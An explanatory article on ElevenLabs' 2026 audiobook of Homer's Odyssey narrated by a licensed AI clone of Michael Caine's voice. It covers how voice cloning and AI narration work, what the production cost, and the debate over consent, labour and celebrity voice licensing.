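# The ElevenLabs audiobook of "The Odyssey" narrated by an AI clone of Michael Caine's voice

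## What ElevenLabs released in June 2026

*The Odyssey* is an audiobook of Homer's epic poem that the audio company ElevenLabs released on 23 June 2026. It runs for 13 hours and 19 minutes and is free, but is available only in ElevenReader, the company's listening app. The narrator is a voice clone of the British actor Michael Caine, which ElevenLabs uses under licence from him. A voice clone is a speech model's imitation of one person's voice that can speak text the person never recorded, and Caine did not read the poem himself. The audiobook also uses twenty other AI voices, along with AI-generated music and sound effects.

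Caine agreed to the use of his voice, and ElevenLabs paid him, so the release avoids the simplest objection to AI voices, which is that someone copied a voice without asking. Many disputes begin that way. Harder questions remain about how much a performer's agreement can cover and how such recordings affect people who narrate books for a living. It is also far from clear that listeners want them. In *Would you let AI Michael Caine read you the ‘Odyssey’?*, the New York Times reporter Alexandra Alter thought the release could become a test case for whether audiobook listeners will accept an AI version of an actor they love.

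### Voice clones and AI narration

Text to speech is software that turns written text into spoken audio. The hard part is delivery, since the same words can call for very different readings. ElevenLabs' founders, Staniszewski and Dabkowski (2026), in *Introducing Eleven v4, our most emotive model*, took the line "I need you to stay calm" as their example. A doctor would say it gently to a frightened patient; a character in a game might shout it at a squad about to go into battle. A good model has to work out from the text which reading fits. (The founders launched that particular model on 28 September 2026, three months after the audiobook came out, so the June recording came from older technology.)

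A voice clone reproduces the sound of a particular person. According to the University of York's *Sir Michael Caine lends his voice to AI deepfake research* (2026), ElevenLabs' technology preserves the tone, accent, cadence and emotional qualities of the original voice. Anyone who knows Caine's films can quickly check the accent, but whether the emotional qualities last through the thirteen-hour audiobook is much more contentious.

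An AI-narrated audiobook is any audiobook narrated by text to speech, whether or not the voice is cloned from a famous person. The term covers two different products, and ElevenReader carries both. In one, the listener chooses a voice and software reads the text, with nobody casting the parts or correcting misjudged lines. On the page for ElevenReader's *Frankenstein* (2026), an e-book with audio, listeners can have Mary Shelley's novel read in Caine's voice or any of more than 1,000 others. The app also reads documents that users import in the voice they choose. When ElevenLabs launched its premium audiobooks, it explained that listeners can also change the narrator of some catalogue titles, if the publisher allows it.

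*The Odyssey* is a fixed recording, the same for everyone who plays it, and people worked on it before release. Different characters have different voices, a format the audiobook industry calls multicast.

### The company and the recording

ElevenLabs, founded in 2022, mainly develops AI models for speech and other audio. Publishers Weekly reported that investors valued the company at $11 billion by early 2026 and that its interest in audiobooks was growing. Authors can have its software convert an e-book to audio for free, or make the recording themselves with its tools, typically for $100 to $200 a book. The company also offers a service called ElevenProductions, in which staff producers make and edit recordings with its models. ElevenLabs announced *The Odyssey* as the service's "first original audiobook".

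Four producers made the recording in just over six weeks, Alter reported. The supporting voices also have human sources. They come from a library of performers' voices built by ElevenLabs, which pays the performers each time someone uses their voices, according to *AI name is Michael Caine* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report carried by the Bangladeshi news agency BSS. Every voice in the audiobook is synthetic, but The Daily Beast's *Oscar Winner's AI-Generated Voice Used for 'The Odyssey'* was misleading about the labour when it described the audiobook as "created entirely by artificial intelligence", because the four producers still had to decide what to keep.

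ElevenLabs credits the narrator differently on two pages. On the landing page, ElevenReader's *The Odyssey* (2026), the credit is "Narrated By Sir Michael Caine's™ AI Voice". On the separate page in the app's catalogue, ElevenReader's *The Odyssey* (2026), it is "Sir Michael Caine™", and the words "official AI voice replica" appear only towards the end of the description below it. Someone who only glanced at the credit line, as most people do with an audiobook, would reasonably conclude that Caine had recorded the narration himself.

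The catalogue page showed 39,400 listens by early November 2026. That is modest for a free recording with a world-famous name on it and press coverage on several continents, though ElevenReader does not explain there how much of the book a person has to play to count as one listen. The 4.1-star rating on the same page pools 1.3 million ratings from Goodreads, Amazon and similar sites, so it reflects what readers think of Homer's poem rather than this recording.

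### The translation

Homer's Greek text is in the public domain, but a translation is a new work with its own copyright. Recent recordings of the poem by well-known actors have used modern translations. Claire Danes read Emily Wilson's 2017 translation, and Ian McKellen read Robert Fagles's 1996 translation. A producer who wants to use one of these needs an agreement with the rights holder.

ElevenLabs used the English translation that William Cullen Bryant, an American poet and newspaper editor, made in the 1870s. It is now in the public domain, as TheWrap noted, so anyone may record it, alter it or give it away. ElevenLabs had no translator to pay, which matters because the recording earns nothing from its listeners.

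Bryant died in 1878, so ElevenLabs also had no translator to ask, which may have mattered as much as the money. A living translator can refuse, or can insist on approving the narrator. Wilson told Alter of serious doubts that an AI voice could do what a human narrator does with a character over the course of a performance. Daniel Mendelsohn, whose translation came out in 2025, was open to the experiment but had narrated that translation's audiobook in person.

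Bryant's translation is free to use, but its language is old. Caine's clone opens with "Tell me, O Muse, of that sagacious man", and the sentence goes on to mention the sacred town of Ilium and the customs of many nations' "dwellers". Victorian verse like this is harder to narrate than plain modern English because the listener depends on the voice to make the grammar clear. Comparing the recording with Danes's or McKellen's therefore means comparing translations as well as voices, and some of the stiffness a listener hears may come from Bryant's text.

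ElevenLabs calls the audiobook an "adaptation" and also says it contains the full poem. The running time is consistent with a full text, since an unabridged English *Odyssey* usually takes about that long to read aloud.

### The film and the showcase

Christopher Nolan's film of *The Odyssey* opened in American cinemas on 17 July 2026, less than four weeks after the audiobook came out. The two productions are unrelated, and Caine is not in the film. ElevenLabs did not mention Nolan in its announcement, but Jack McDermott, who leads its mobile growth and marketing, told Alter that the company meant to take advantage of the interest the film had generated.

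Caine's name made it easy to connect the audiobook with Nolan. According to Dark Horizons' *AI Michael Caine Voices “Odyssey” Audiobook*, he had appeared in at least half a dozen of Nolan's films, including the *Dark Knight* trilogy, *Inception* and *Interstellar*. Dustin Blank, ElevenLabs' head of partnerships, told Variety that the company chose Caine because he is "a national treasure" whose voice means a great deal to many people. Alter gave the more practical explanation that Caine had signed with the company the previous autumn, so his voice was already available. These reasons are compatible, and Caine's long association with Nolan probably helped.

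McDermott said the other motive was advertising. The company wanted an impressive example of what it called responsible use of an iconic voice, and it hoped the recording would show authors and other creators what they could make with ElevenReader. Authors and publishers might then bring their books to the app, and other companies might license a famous voice through the Iconic Marketplace, which ElevenLabs opened in November 2025 and which features Caine's clone.

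A showcase does not have to recover its costs from listeners, and a company will put more care into it than into routine work. *The Odyssey* is therefore decent evidence of what ElevenLabs could make in mid-2026 when it was trying hard, but it does little to show that audiobooks with celebrity voice clones can cover their costs or that the average one will sound as good.

### Earlier recordings with dead actors' voices

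In 2025, ElevenLabs released an audiobook of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* narrated by a clone of Judy Garland's voice. The A.V. Club's *Odysseus to face AI-generated Michael Caine in new The Odyssey audiobook* noted that, like the Odyssey audiobook, it came out just before a big film, in this case *Wicked: For Good*. A clone of Laurence Olivier's voice has also read Sherlock Holmes for the company, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The ‘Odyssey,’ One of the World’s Oldest Stories, Gets a Modern Spin*. L. Frank Baum's novel, the Holmes stories and Bryant's translation of Homer are all in the public domain in the United States.

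Garland died in 1969 and Olivier in 1989, too early to have had any view on voice clones, and permission to use their voices has to come from whoever now controls the rights. Caine was alive, aged 93, and could turn the project down, put his name to a public statement about it, or complain if he disliked the result. A living star is therefore a much better advertisement than a dead one for a company that wants to present voice cloning as something done with performers.

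By early December 2026, ElevenLabs had not publicised a second ElevenProductions original. In late November, ElevenReader's *Explore Audiobooks & Podcasts* catalogue still listed *The Odyssey* among its top picks, alongside other free classics. One of these, a version of *Frankenstein*, may be a second original. It runs 5 hours and 10 minutes, while the e-book version takes just over eight hours, which suggests an abridgement or adaptation. The catalogue entry lists only the title, author, length and price, so it is unclear who made it.

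### What Caine did

Caine won Academy Awards in a career that ran from *Alfie* and *The Italian Job* to Christopher Nolan's films. He gave up acting in 2023 after *The Great Escaper*, according to Petryszyn (2026) in *AI sklonowało głos Michaela Caine'a. Wszystko na potrzeby audiobooka Homera*, though JoBlo's *An AI clone of Michael Caine will narrate The Odyssey audiobook* describes him as "largely retired". The clone therefore probably did not replace a performance he would otherwise have given. Narrating thirteen hours of verse is hard at any age and may be too much for a man of 93.

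In November 2025, Caine licensed his voice to ElevenLabs for the Iconic Marketplace, and the *Odyssey* recording followed from that deal. He was paid for the use of his voice. The Daily Beast also reported that he "consulted on the audiobook" but gave no details, so the consulting could have been anything from long sessions adjusting the clone's delivery to a single phone call.

The A.V. Club, citing Variety, reported that Caine had approved marketing materials such as the trailer. Variety could not confirm that he had heard the finished audiobook, so the public evidence of his approval is stronger for the publicity than for the thirteen hours of narration.

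Caine's published statement endorses the project in the ordinary language of publicity, but it does not show whether he had a say in how the clone reads any scene. He praises Homer's story and the way the project combines "classical storytelling with digital innovation". The version sent to the press also says the poem is "brought vividly to life through ElevenReader's cutting-edge technology". The company's own announcement omits that phrase, and in it Caine adds that it was a pleasure to be part of the retelling.

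Caine has continued to support the technology. In August 2026 the University of York announced that he had lent his voice to a study in which members of the public will hear samples of his ElevenLabs clone alongside genuine recordings and try to tell them apart. He said he was pleased to help if the work could protect artists and guard the public against harmful deepfakes. The university added that he polices unauthorised uses of his name and likeness. Given this, and that he lent out his clone a second time within two months, he probably understood what a voice clone is when he signed the first agreement. It is not known how closely he supervised what ElevenLabs then did with the clone.

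## How a recording like this is made

ElevenLabs has published little about how it cloned Caine's voice or how its producers turned the poem into a recording. But it describes its cloning methods and production service in general terms, and researchers elsewhere have explained similar systems in detail, so it is possible to work out roughly how the recording was made.

### Cloning the voice

A clone is made from recordings of the speaker, which have to be clean. *Professional Voice Cloning*, ElevenLabs' guide for customers, warns that the model will also copy background noise, echo and every "um". The clone picks up the manner of speaking too, so someone who wants one for audiobooks should supply recordings of themselves reading a book in the tone they want. Caine is best known from films, where he speaks in short exchanges, often over music. ElevenLabs did not say in its announcement which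 recordings it used.

Software then converts the sound into a compact code. A digital recording of speech may contain 24,000 measurements a second, which is too many for a model to predict one at a time. The *MOSS-TTS Technical Report* (SII-OpenMOSS Team, 2026) describes a system that divides each second into 12.5 frames and represents each frame with up to 32 whole numbers. Each number identifies an entry in its own list of 1,024 patterns. The first pattern roughly matches the sound, and each later one corrects some of the remaining error. A second of speech becomes at most 400 numbers, called audio tokens, which a decoder can turn back into sound.

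A speech model learns to predict these tokens from text, much as a language model predicts the next word. The OpenMOSS team trained its model on millions of hours of recordings. Once trained, a model can read almost anything aloud, but it still needs some indication of whose voice to use.

One solution is a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that describes how a person sounds. Software computes it from a sample, and two recordings of the same person should give similar lists even if the words differ. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Audiobook-CC*, used one in a system they built for multicast audiobooks at the Chinese audio company Ximalaya. Their model generates a passage one token at a time, and the probability of a passage of N tokens is

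P(u₁, …, u_N) = ∏ P(u_j | V, C, E, W, u₁, …, u_{j−1})

where the symbol ∏ multiplies together the probabilities of all N tokens. W is the text to speak and V is the speaker embedding. C stands for the neighbouring sentences, E for any instruction about emotion, volume or speed, and the remaining terms for the tokens the model has already generated. With a different person's embedding in place of V, the same sentence comes out in that person's voice. The sample does not have to contain any of the words in W, so a clone can speak lines that its owner never recorded.

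ElevenLabs' *Voice cloning* describes the two kinds of clone the company offers. For an Instant Voice Clone, the model stays unchanged and uses a sample of the speaker's voice as a reference whenever it generates speech. One or two minutes of audio is enough, but a voice sampled from calm narration may sound different when the text calls for strong emotion. For a Professional Voice Clone, ElevenLabs trains the model further on the speaker's recordings, which changes its parameters. This requires at least 30 minutes of audio, and preferably two to three hours. Training usually takes three to six hours. The company considers professional clones more consistent and better at emotion, and recommends them for finished products.

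Caine's clone is presumably a professional one, though the announcement does not specify the type. Under ElevenLabs' ordinary rules, customers may make a professional clone only of their own voice, even if another person consents to being cloned, and must read some lines aloud to prove who they are. Judy Garland and Laurence Olivier were dead and could not do this, so ElevenLabs must have another procedure for at least some of its stars.

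ElevenLabs did not name the model behind the recording, crediting only its "AI audio models". Eleven v3 is a reasonable guess, since it was designed for expressive reading and had been available for about a year by then. But professional clones also train automatically on an older model, Multilingual v2, and producers could have used more than one.

Narration can sound better when the cloned voice copies its sample less closely. Liu and colleagues trained one version of their system to reproduce the recording it was given as a voice sample, and another on pairs of different recordings by the same speaker. The first version stayed closer to the speaker, scoring 0.87 against 0.69 on a similarity measure where 1 is a perfect match, but listeners rated the second higher, at 3.86 out of 5 against 3.45. The first had probably copied the sample's rhythm and mood along with the voice, which left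 little room to adapt its delivery to new words. This is a problem for a clone of Caine, because much of what people recognise in him is rhythm. Alter described the clone's delivery as a "distinctive, gravelly staccato". A producer who wants a scene read differently may have to accept a voice that sounds less like him.

### From text to finished audio

Little is public about the production of *The Odyssey* beyond the size of the team, the six-week schedule and the number of voices. Neither ElevenLabs' announcement nor Alter's report includes a cast list or an account of how much the producers had to redo. According to Publishers Weekly's *ElevenLabs Valued at $11B Doubles Down on Audiobooks*, the company's production teams generally handle casting, direction, editing, post-production and quality control. The rest of this section describes general practice, and the producers of *The Odyssey*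 may have worked differently.

Before generating any audio, someone has to divide the text between the narrator and the characters, though software can make a first attempt. *From Script to Drama* (2026) describes a system in which a language model receives up to 6,000 characters of text from a story, lists everyone in it, and describes a suitable voice for each in no more than 20 words.

The Odyssey makes this step harder than most modern novels would. In Books 9 to 12, Odysseus himself tells his hosts about the Cyclops, Circe and his journey to the dead. A producer can leave those books to the narrator or give them to the voice that plays Odysseus, but the second choice removes the star of the recording from four of the poem's 24 books. The producer must also decide whether the Cyclops gets his own voice when Odysseus quotes him. A separate voice would make the scene livelier, but listeners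 might forget that the story comes only from Odysseus, who is an accomplished liar.

For the next step, casting, ElevenLabs' customers can choose from more than 10,000 voices in its Voice Library or create one with a tool called Voice Design, described in the company's *Introducing Audiobooks in ElevenCreative*. Researchers have also automated this step. In *AuDirector* (2026), a language model casts each part from 320 voice samples with written descriptions, while the system in *Deep Dubbing* (2025) generates a new voice from a character's age, gender and personality. People still try voices out, though. Simon Patrick, who makes audiobooks for independent authors with ElevenLabs' tools, told the podcast The Creative Penn in June 2025 that producers should generate the first chapter in five or six voices before choosing one.

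The *Odyssey* has more than twenty speaking characters, so some of the supporting voices must play several parts, unless Caine's clone speaks for the minor figures. Disguises complicate the casting further, because Athena visits Telemachus in the form of a family friend and Odysseus comes home dressed as a beggar. If the beggar sounds exactly like Odysseus, it is hard to believe that nobody recognises him, but a listener who has lost track of the plot may not recognise him in a different voice.

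The producers then generate the speech in passages and listen to the results. Speech models choose their tokens partly at random, so the same text can come out well once and badly the next time. *Taming Long-form Text-to-Speech* (2026) therefore tested every text ten times and counted the worst result as well as the average. Producers may be able to fix a bad reading just by generating it again, and ElevenLabs lets users regenerate a single paragraph.

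If another attempt does not help, the producer has to give directions. Eleven v3 accepts bracketed instructions in the text, which affect the delivery but are not read aloud. ElevenLabs' sales page *Turn your manuscript into a studio-quality audiobook in minutes* includes the opening of a Mark Twain story with the labels "thoughtful", "muttering" and "chuckles". Before these labels existed, Patrick sometimes had to add phrases such as "he whispered" to the text to get the right tone.

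Pauses can be hard to control. A user who recorded technical material with ElevenLabs' software found that the command for a half-second pause made the voice sound "completely robotic", and that commas and ellipses worked better (*Eleven Labs Reflections*, on a Duke University site, 2025). A producer of *The Odyssey* may therefore have had to repunctuate Bryant's translation for the model, and the script would then no longer match the printed poem.

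Mispronunciations also need correcting. Patrick recalled a voice that read "desert" as "dessert". A pronunciation dictionary lets a producer fix a word once for a whole book, which helps in a poem where the same names recur hundreds of times. Some models, including MOSS-TTS, also accept phonetic spelling for individual words. Bryant generally used Latin names, such as Ulysses and Jove, so the producers had to decide whether to keep them for an audience that had just seen trailers for a film about Odysseus. They also needed consistent pronunciations of Telemachus, Eurycleia and Alcinous, which English speakers pronounce in different ways.

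Finally, the producers add music and effects and adjust the levels so the words stay clear. ElevenLabs says that in its managed productions a human editor reviews every line and audio engineers do the final mixing. If that happened here, someone listened closely to all thirteen hours. It is uncertain whether Caine also listened to the whole recording.

### The first lines

Bryant wrote in blank verse: unrhymed lines of about ten syllables, with the stress usually on every second one. The poem begins:

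> Tell me, O Muse, of that sagacious man  
> Who, having overthrown the sacred town

The next line, "Of Ilium, wandered far and visited", starts with the town's name. If the voice pauses at the end of each printed line, it separates the town from its name and then "visited" from the places Odysseus visited. If it ignores the line endings, the passage sounds like rather stiff prose. A good reader of verse usually does something in between, perhaps lengthening "town" slightly without stopping. No punctuation mark indicates that kind of lengthening, so a producer may have to regenerate the line until the timing is right.

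The next line is "The capitals of many nations, learned", and it needs a distinct break at the comma. Without one, a listener will hear that many nations learned something. Odysseus is the one who learned, but the "who" that governs all these verbs came two lines earlier, so the delivery has to make it clear that the list is still going. Caine's staccato is a poor fit for this because short, separate phrases each sound finished.

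Most people would pronounce "Ilium" with three syllables, but the line has ten syllables only if the word has two, roughly "Ill-yum". A producer could enter the shorter form in the pronunciation dictionary, but this might puzzle listeners who know the usual one.

The producers also had to choose a mood for the opening, whose words could suit a prayer, a command or an old man telling a story. Alter reported that Caine's voice enters over "a soft, melancholy orchestral score", so they evidently wanted it to sound sad. That interpretation is defensible, since the lines mention great suffering, but it came from the producers rather than from Caine.

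### Thirteen hours of speech

A passage that sounds good on its own may still be read wrongly for its place in the story. In Book 23, Penelope tells a servant to move the marriage bed out of the bedroom for her guest. The order sounds hospitable, but she is testing whether the guest is Odysseus, who built the bed around a living olive tree and knows it cannot be moved. His angry reply proves who he is. A human narrator who has read ahead can make Penelope sound slightly calculating. The system that Liu and colleagues built receives only the sentences immediately before and after the one it is speaking, which may not be enough to reveal the test.

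Instructing a model to speak with a particular emotion does not always work. When Liu and colleagues asked their system for strong anger, it scored 0.72 out of 1 on a test of whether software could recognise the emotion in sentences with angry content, but 0.31 in sentences whose words had nothing to do with anger. The test was in Chinese and the system dates from 2025, so newer models may well do better. The limitation matters for the *Odyssey* because its characters often conceal what they feel, and in those scenes the words are the least useful guide to the emotion.

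The other difficulty is consistency. Ghosh, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *MagpieTTS-LF* that leading models sound very natural for 2 to 20 seconds, but most have no built-in way to produce a whole paragraph. The usual solution is to generate sentences separately and join them. Because the model starts afresh with each sentence, loudness and pace can jump at the joins, and intonation does not carry over.

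Generating a long stretch of speech in one go avoids joins, but errors can build up. *Speaking Longer Than Learned* (2026) includes a test of this in a model called VoXtream2, with texts taken from recordings of up to four minutes. According to speech-recognition software, 2.74% of the words were wrong in the first ten seconds and 11.23% between 40 and 50 seconds. Similarity to the original speaker fell from 0.760 to 0.695 between those two intervals and kept falling.

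This gradual change of voice is known as speaker drift, and *A Novel Automatic Framework for Speaker Drift Detection in Synthesized Speech* (2026) proposes a way to detect it automatically. Every system in *A Comprehensive Objective Evaluation of Modern Text-to-Speech for Turkish* (2026) lost some similarity to its speaker as an utterance went on, though some lost very little. Drift would be easy to miss in a short sample, but in an audiobook the narrator could sound slightly different by the end of a chapter.

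Ghosh and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA tried to get the benefits of both methods. Their system generates one sentence at a time but carries over the end of the previous sentence, including the model's internal representation of it. They compared it with three other systems on twenty English passages of three to four minutes each.

| System | Words wrong | Similarity to speaker (1 = identical) | Change in loudness between sentences |
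|---|---|---|---|
| MagpieTTS-LF | 2.5% | 0.979 | 14.0 dB |
| Qwen3-TTS | 4.5% | 0.958 | 17.9 dB |
| XTTS | 5.1% | 0.929 | 30.6 dB |
| VibeVoice | 11.5% | 0.848 | 28.9 dB |

Carrying the context over seems to help, especially with loudness. Pitch changed between sentences by about the same amount in all four systems. The loudness figures are hard to interpret on their own, however, because people also get louder and softer from one sentence to the next, and Ghosh and colleagues did not measure a human reader in the same way.

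Rankings like this also depend heavily on who runs the test. VibeVoice got 11.5% of the words wrong in NVIDIA's comparison but only 1.78% of the English words in *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026), which used different passages and a different transcription program. In both comparisons, the testers' own system made the fewest errors. The general pattern is therefore more reliable than any single score.

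The newest systems handle long passages better than earlier ones did. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026) reports error rates for English speech generated in one pass of 3.30% for short texts, 6.72% for medium ones and 4.85% for long ones. A competing model got almost half the words wrong on the long texts. But the long texts in this research are usually much shorter than an audiobook. The benchmark in *Fish Audio S2 Technical Report* (2026) was designed for speech of up to about 185 seconds, and *The Odyssey* lasts more than 250 times as long. Even MOSS-TTS, which the OpenMOSS team trained specially on long recordings, is meant for outputs of around an hour.

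None of these tests included ElevenLabs' models, and the audiobook's producers didn't need to generate thirteen hours in one pass. If they worked paragraph by paragraph, as the company's software allows, the joins between passages probably gave them more trouble than drift within a passage. Twenty-one voices require many more joins than a single narrator, because every change of speaker adds one. Some unevenness at those joins is easier to forgive, because listeners expect two characters to sound different.

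The published research closest to this kind of production is still that of Liu and colleagues, who tested their system on whole chapters with narration and dialogue. Fifty native Chinese speakers rated samples from the chapters, and the system scored 4.25 out of 5, against 3.88 and 3.72 for two earlier systems. The abstract reports a 14% gain over the stronger of these, but according to the paper's own table that is the gain over the weaker one, and the gain over the stronger is about 10%. The listeners were not asked to rate a human narrator, so the ratings don't show how close such a system comes to one.

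### Labour and cost

If the four producers each worked 40 hours a week for six weeks, they spent 960 hours on *The Odyssey*. With the recording's length rounded to thirteen hours, that is about 74 hours of work per finished hour, the audiobook trade's term for an hour of completed recording. Alter did not report that they worked only on this project, and the true figure could be far lower if they had others.

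On its sales page, ElevenLabs says conventional production costs $500 to $1,000 per finished hour and takes 6 to 12 weeks. A thirteen-hour book with one narrator would then cost $6,500 to $13,000. At an assumed rate of $40 an hour, the producers' 960 hours would cost $38,400. That would fall to $13,000 only if they earned about $14 an hour, which is implausibly little for skilled audio work, or spent about a third of that time on the project. *The Odyssey* may therefore have cost more to make than an ordinary recording by one human narrator, even before Caine's fee. It took just over six weeks, so it was no faster than the quickest conventional production.

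That comparison is not quite fair, because a single narrator would not have produced the same thing. A conventional recording with twenty-one actors, original music and sound effects would cost much more than $13,000, but ElevenLabs does not give a price for one. The company also has an interest in making conventional production look expensive, so its figures are only a rough guide. Since this was the first original from ElevenProductions, the producers may also have spent some of their time on methods they can reuse.

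Ordinary AI narration takes far less work. Patrick told The Creative Penn that he spent 18 hours editing the audiobook of *Death Valley*, a novella by the podcast's host, Joanna Penn. The recording uses a clone of Penn's voice and runs for six and a half hours, so each finished hour took about 2.8 hours to edit. At that rate, one person could edit a plain, single-voice reading of *The Odyssey* in about 36 hours, although Bryant's verse would probably slow them down.

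## The case for licensed voice clones

Most of the people who publicly defend recordings like *The Odyssey* stand to gain from them. ElevenLabs pays Caine for his voice and employs Dustin Blank and Jack McDermott. The actor Matthew McConaughey, who argues most forcefully that consent is what matters, is an investor in the company. An exception is the translator Daniel Mendelsohn, who has no stake in ElevenLabs and reads his own translation of the poem in a rival audiobook for Penguin. People who stand to gain can still be right, and their arguments differ enough to need separate answers.

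### Consent and payment

Someone who clones a voice without permission takes something that belongs to another person. If that is what makes an impersonation wrong, then a clone is acceptable once the owner of the voice has agreed to it and been paid.

McConaughey made his case for licensing to an audience of students in early 2026. Roytburg (2026), in *Matthew McConaughey sounds the alarm for artists in fight against AI misuse*, quoted his advice to performers to "own yourself". Companies would then have to ask before using a voice, and its owner could "say yes for this amount… or no". McConaughey has registered trademarks on his image and catchphrases for this purpose. He also argued that cloning is already here and that moral objections alone will not stop it. That is hard to dispute when a usable clone needs only a minute or two of audio.

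Roytburg did not mention McConaughey's investment, which ElevenLabs had announced three months earlier. A company that licenses voices benefits when performers start to think of their voices as property. But the advice would be just as useful to an actor who intended to refuse every offer.

ElevenLabs makes a similar case for its Iconic Marketplace, which it calls "performer-first" in *Announcing partnership with Sir Michael Caine to newly launched Iconic Marketplace*. The company says the rights holder must approve every commercial use and sign terms before ElevenLabs generates any audio, according to PYMNTS's *ElevenLabs Lets Brands Rent History's Most Famous Voices*. A performer could therefore accept an audiobook and turn down an advertisement. For private listening, however, anyone with the ElevenReader app can have Caine's clone read a document they have imported, and he cannot approve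 each one.

The argument is weaker when the person being cloned is dead. The marketplace opened with more than 25 other voices, including Maya Angelou's and Alan Turing's. ElevenLabs says its partnerships with agencies that represent such figures are rooted in "respect, consent, and creative authenticity", but Turing died in 1954 and could not have agreed to a voice clone. An heir's permission may settle who gets the money, but it is a much less reliable guide to what the dead person would have wanted.

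A film star is also in a stronger position to negotiate a price than someone whose voice a customer can easily replace. By November 2025, ElevenLabs had paid over $11 million to contributors to its Voice Library, which then held more than 10,000 voices. That averages about $1,100 a voice since the payments began, and a few popular voices probably earned most of the money.

Caine's agreement also does not bind anyone else, including other narrators and listeners. TheWrap recalled the online outrage at his and McConaughey's deals, although both men had plainly consented. Defenders can reply that nobody needs a competitor's permission to take a job. Ian McKellen did not ask less famous narrators before recording the *Odyssey*, and few people would say he should have. This reply is good for a single book but less convincing for a catalogue of thousands, because McKellen can record only so many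 books a year and a clone has no such limit.

### Work after illness or retirement

When Caine joined the marketplace, he said the technology could "preserve and share voices", both his own and other people's. "It's not about replacing voices; it's about amplifying them," he added.

Patrick Darling, a 32-year-old musician in Britain, sang in an Irish folk band until motor neurone disease left him able to speak only a few words, according to The Star's *AI helps musician sing again after he lost voice to disease* (2026). He used ElevenLabs' software to recreate his singing voice from recordings made before his diagnosis, and in February 2026 he performed a new song in London with his former bandmates. "For the first time in years, I could hear myself sing again," he said in ElevenLabs' *When Humanity Meets Technology*. The concert was also a showcase for ElevenLabs, which hosted it and had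 a staff member help him make the song, but Darling is the best authority on what it meant to him.

The American actor Eric Dane, who had the same disease, recreated his speaking voice shortly before he died. His widow, Rebecca Gayheart Dane, said their daughters would always be able to hear it. ElevenLabs provides these voices free to people who have permanently lost their own. The company's *Honoring Eric Dane’s Legacy at SXSW* reports that it has helped about 7,000 people in 49 countries.

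Caine's situation is not much like Darling's. He left acting by choice at 90, after a leading role with "incredible reviews", and asked what he could do to beat that, as A.frame's *Essential Michael Caine Films to Watch* recounts. Darling also wrote the words he sang and helped build the song around them, whereas four producers decided how Caine's clone would read someone else's words in *The Odyssey*. Caine mostly allowed other people to work with his voice, so it is a stretch to say that he "went on working".

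Caine's defenders might answer that a retired man can reasonably want the income and audience a clone gives him without spending thirteen hours in a studio. Musicians live off old recordings for decades, and few people think they should have to sing the song again each time. This is a sound argument for letting Caine sell the licence, but it does little to establish whether the result is a performance by him.

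Translation is another use. McConaughey has a Spanish audio edition of his newsletter, *Lyrics of Livin'*, in a clone of his own voice, and CTech's *From resistance to adoption* notes that licensees can have Caine's voice dubbed into dozens of languages. A Spanish-speaking fan hears something close to McConaughey instead of a stand-in. However, performers who don't speak the language can approve the deal but have to rely on someone else to judge how their clones sound.

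### Books with no audio edition

ElevenLabs executives told Alter that the company uses AI narration mostly for titles that probably would not otherwise have had an audio edition. Bob Carrigan, chief executive of the audiobook seller Audible, said in Publishers Weekly's *Audible Expands Catalog with AI Narration and Translation Services* (2025) that between 2% and 5% of books are available in audio. Amazon's *Learn more about audiobooks with virtual voice* gives 5% for the books on its site. Amazon owns Audible and both sell AI narration, so the two estimates are not independent. But even if the true share were several times higher, most books would still have no recording.

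Carrigan also said that reaching roughly a million titles had taken close to 30 years. If a million titles are 5% of all books, another 19 million have no audio edition, and recording them at the same average pace would take about 570 years. These numbers are rough, and many of those books would have no audience in any format, but human narrators are still not going to record them all.

The strongest example for this argument is ElevenLabs' agreement with the publisher HarperCollins. ElevenLabs would narrate older series in HarperCollins's foreign-language business, while the publisher kept recording with actors. Mati Staniszewski, ElevenLabs' chief executive, said that without AI "there simply wouldn't be the time or resources". In a Publishers Weekly feature that reads like an advertisement, McDermott likewise called AI narration "one part of an ecosystem" that includes human narrators.

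Some support comes from outside the industry. CELA, a library service for Canadians with print disabilities, launched a pilot of five magazines with AI voices. Laurie Davidson of CELA stressed that readers need news magazines while the content is still relevant. The service is asking those readers what they think of the result. Because CELA has nothing to sell them, the trial is a better sign of need than Carrigan's percentages, though it is small and covers no books.

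The weak point of this argument is the claim that a book "would not otherwise" have been recorded. Only the publisher knows whether that is true, and the answer depends on its own budget. A publisher that cuts its spending on human narrators can truthfully say that more and more of its books would have gone unrecorded. The claim is easier to believe about an old series in a small market than about a new novel that would have had a modest human recording five years ago.

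This argument also has little to do with famous voices. A neglected history of drainage needs a clear, pleasant narrator, and any of the 10,000 voices in the library might do, so a star's fee would only make the recording more expensive.

This argument does not apply to the *Odyssey*, which needs another audio edition less than almost any other poem. Besides the recordings by Danes, McKellen and Mendelsohn, Audible sells one by Charlton Griffin, who reads A. T. Murray's translation.

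ElevenLabs can reasonably reply that the recording was a demonstration for authors, as McDermott said. A famous poem suits that purpose because people can compare the result with human readings. The benefit would come later, when someone with an unrecorded book tries the same tools. So far that benefit is only hoped for, and the demonstration could equally persuade a publisher to use the tools instead of hiring a narrator.

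The other reply is about the kind of production that voice clones make possible. Madeline Shue of ElevenLabs said such work was "previously not possible" with a small team and a short timeline. The A.V. Club quoted her with some sarcasm about unemployed actors. Conventional studios regularly make multicast audiobooks, so her claim is about resources. A small press that could afford only one narrator might now be able to produce an audiobook with twenty voices and a score. This argument fits *The Odyssey* better than the one about unrecorded books, provided that listeners want Homer with sound effects.

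### A poem made for performance

Performers recited the *Odyssey* to audiences, as its composers expected. Mendelsohn told Alter, "If you want to be pedantic, the real way to experience these epics is ..." McDermott said in ElevenLabs' announcement that people had passed such stories down for centuries "through voice and written text" and that the audiobook "builds on that tradition".

The poem has also survived many adaptations. Smithsonian magazine listed Dante's *Inferno*, James Joyce's *Ulysses* and Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* among the works it influenced. Mendelsohn thought AI could add to them. "These things have been infinitely adapted," he said, so "why not?"

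The Odyssey was meant to be heard, so putting it into a new medium is not improper. This is a weaker argument for AI narration in particular, because it is just as good a reason to listen to McKellen.

The comparison with ancient performance is also looser than McDermott suggests. In Book 8, a singer called Demodocus entertains the court where Odysseus is a guest. Odysseus asks for the story of the wooden horse and weeps when he hears it, and the king notices and tells Demodocus to stop. The audience therefore helps shape the performance, which a recording doesn't allow. But that is true of every audiobook, so anyone who rejects the AI version on these grounds has to reject Danes's and McKellen's as well.

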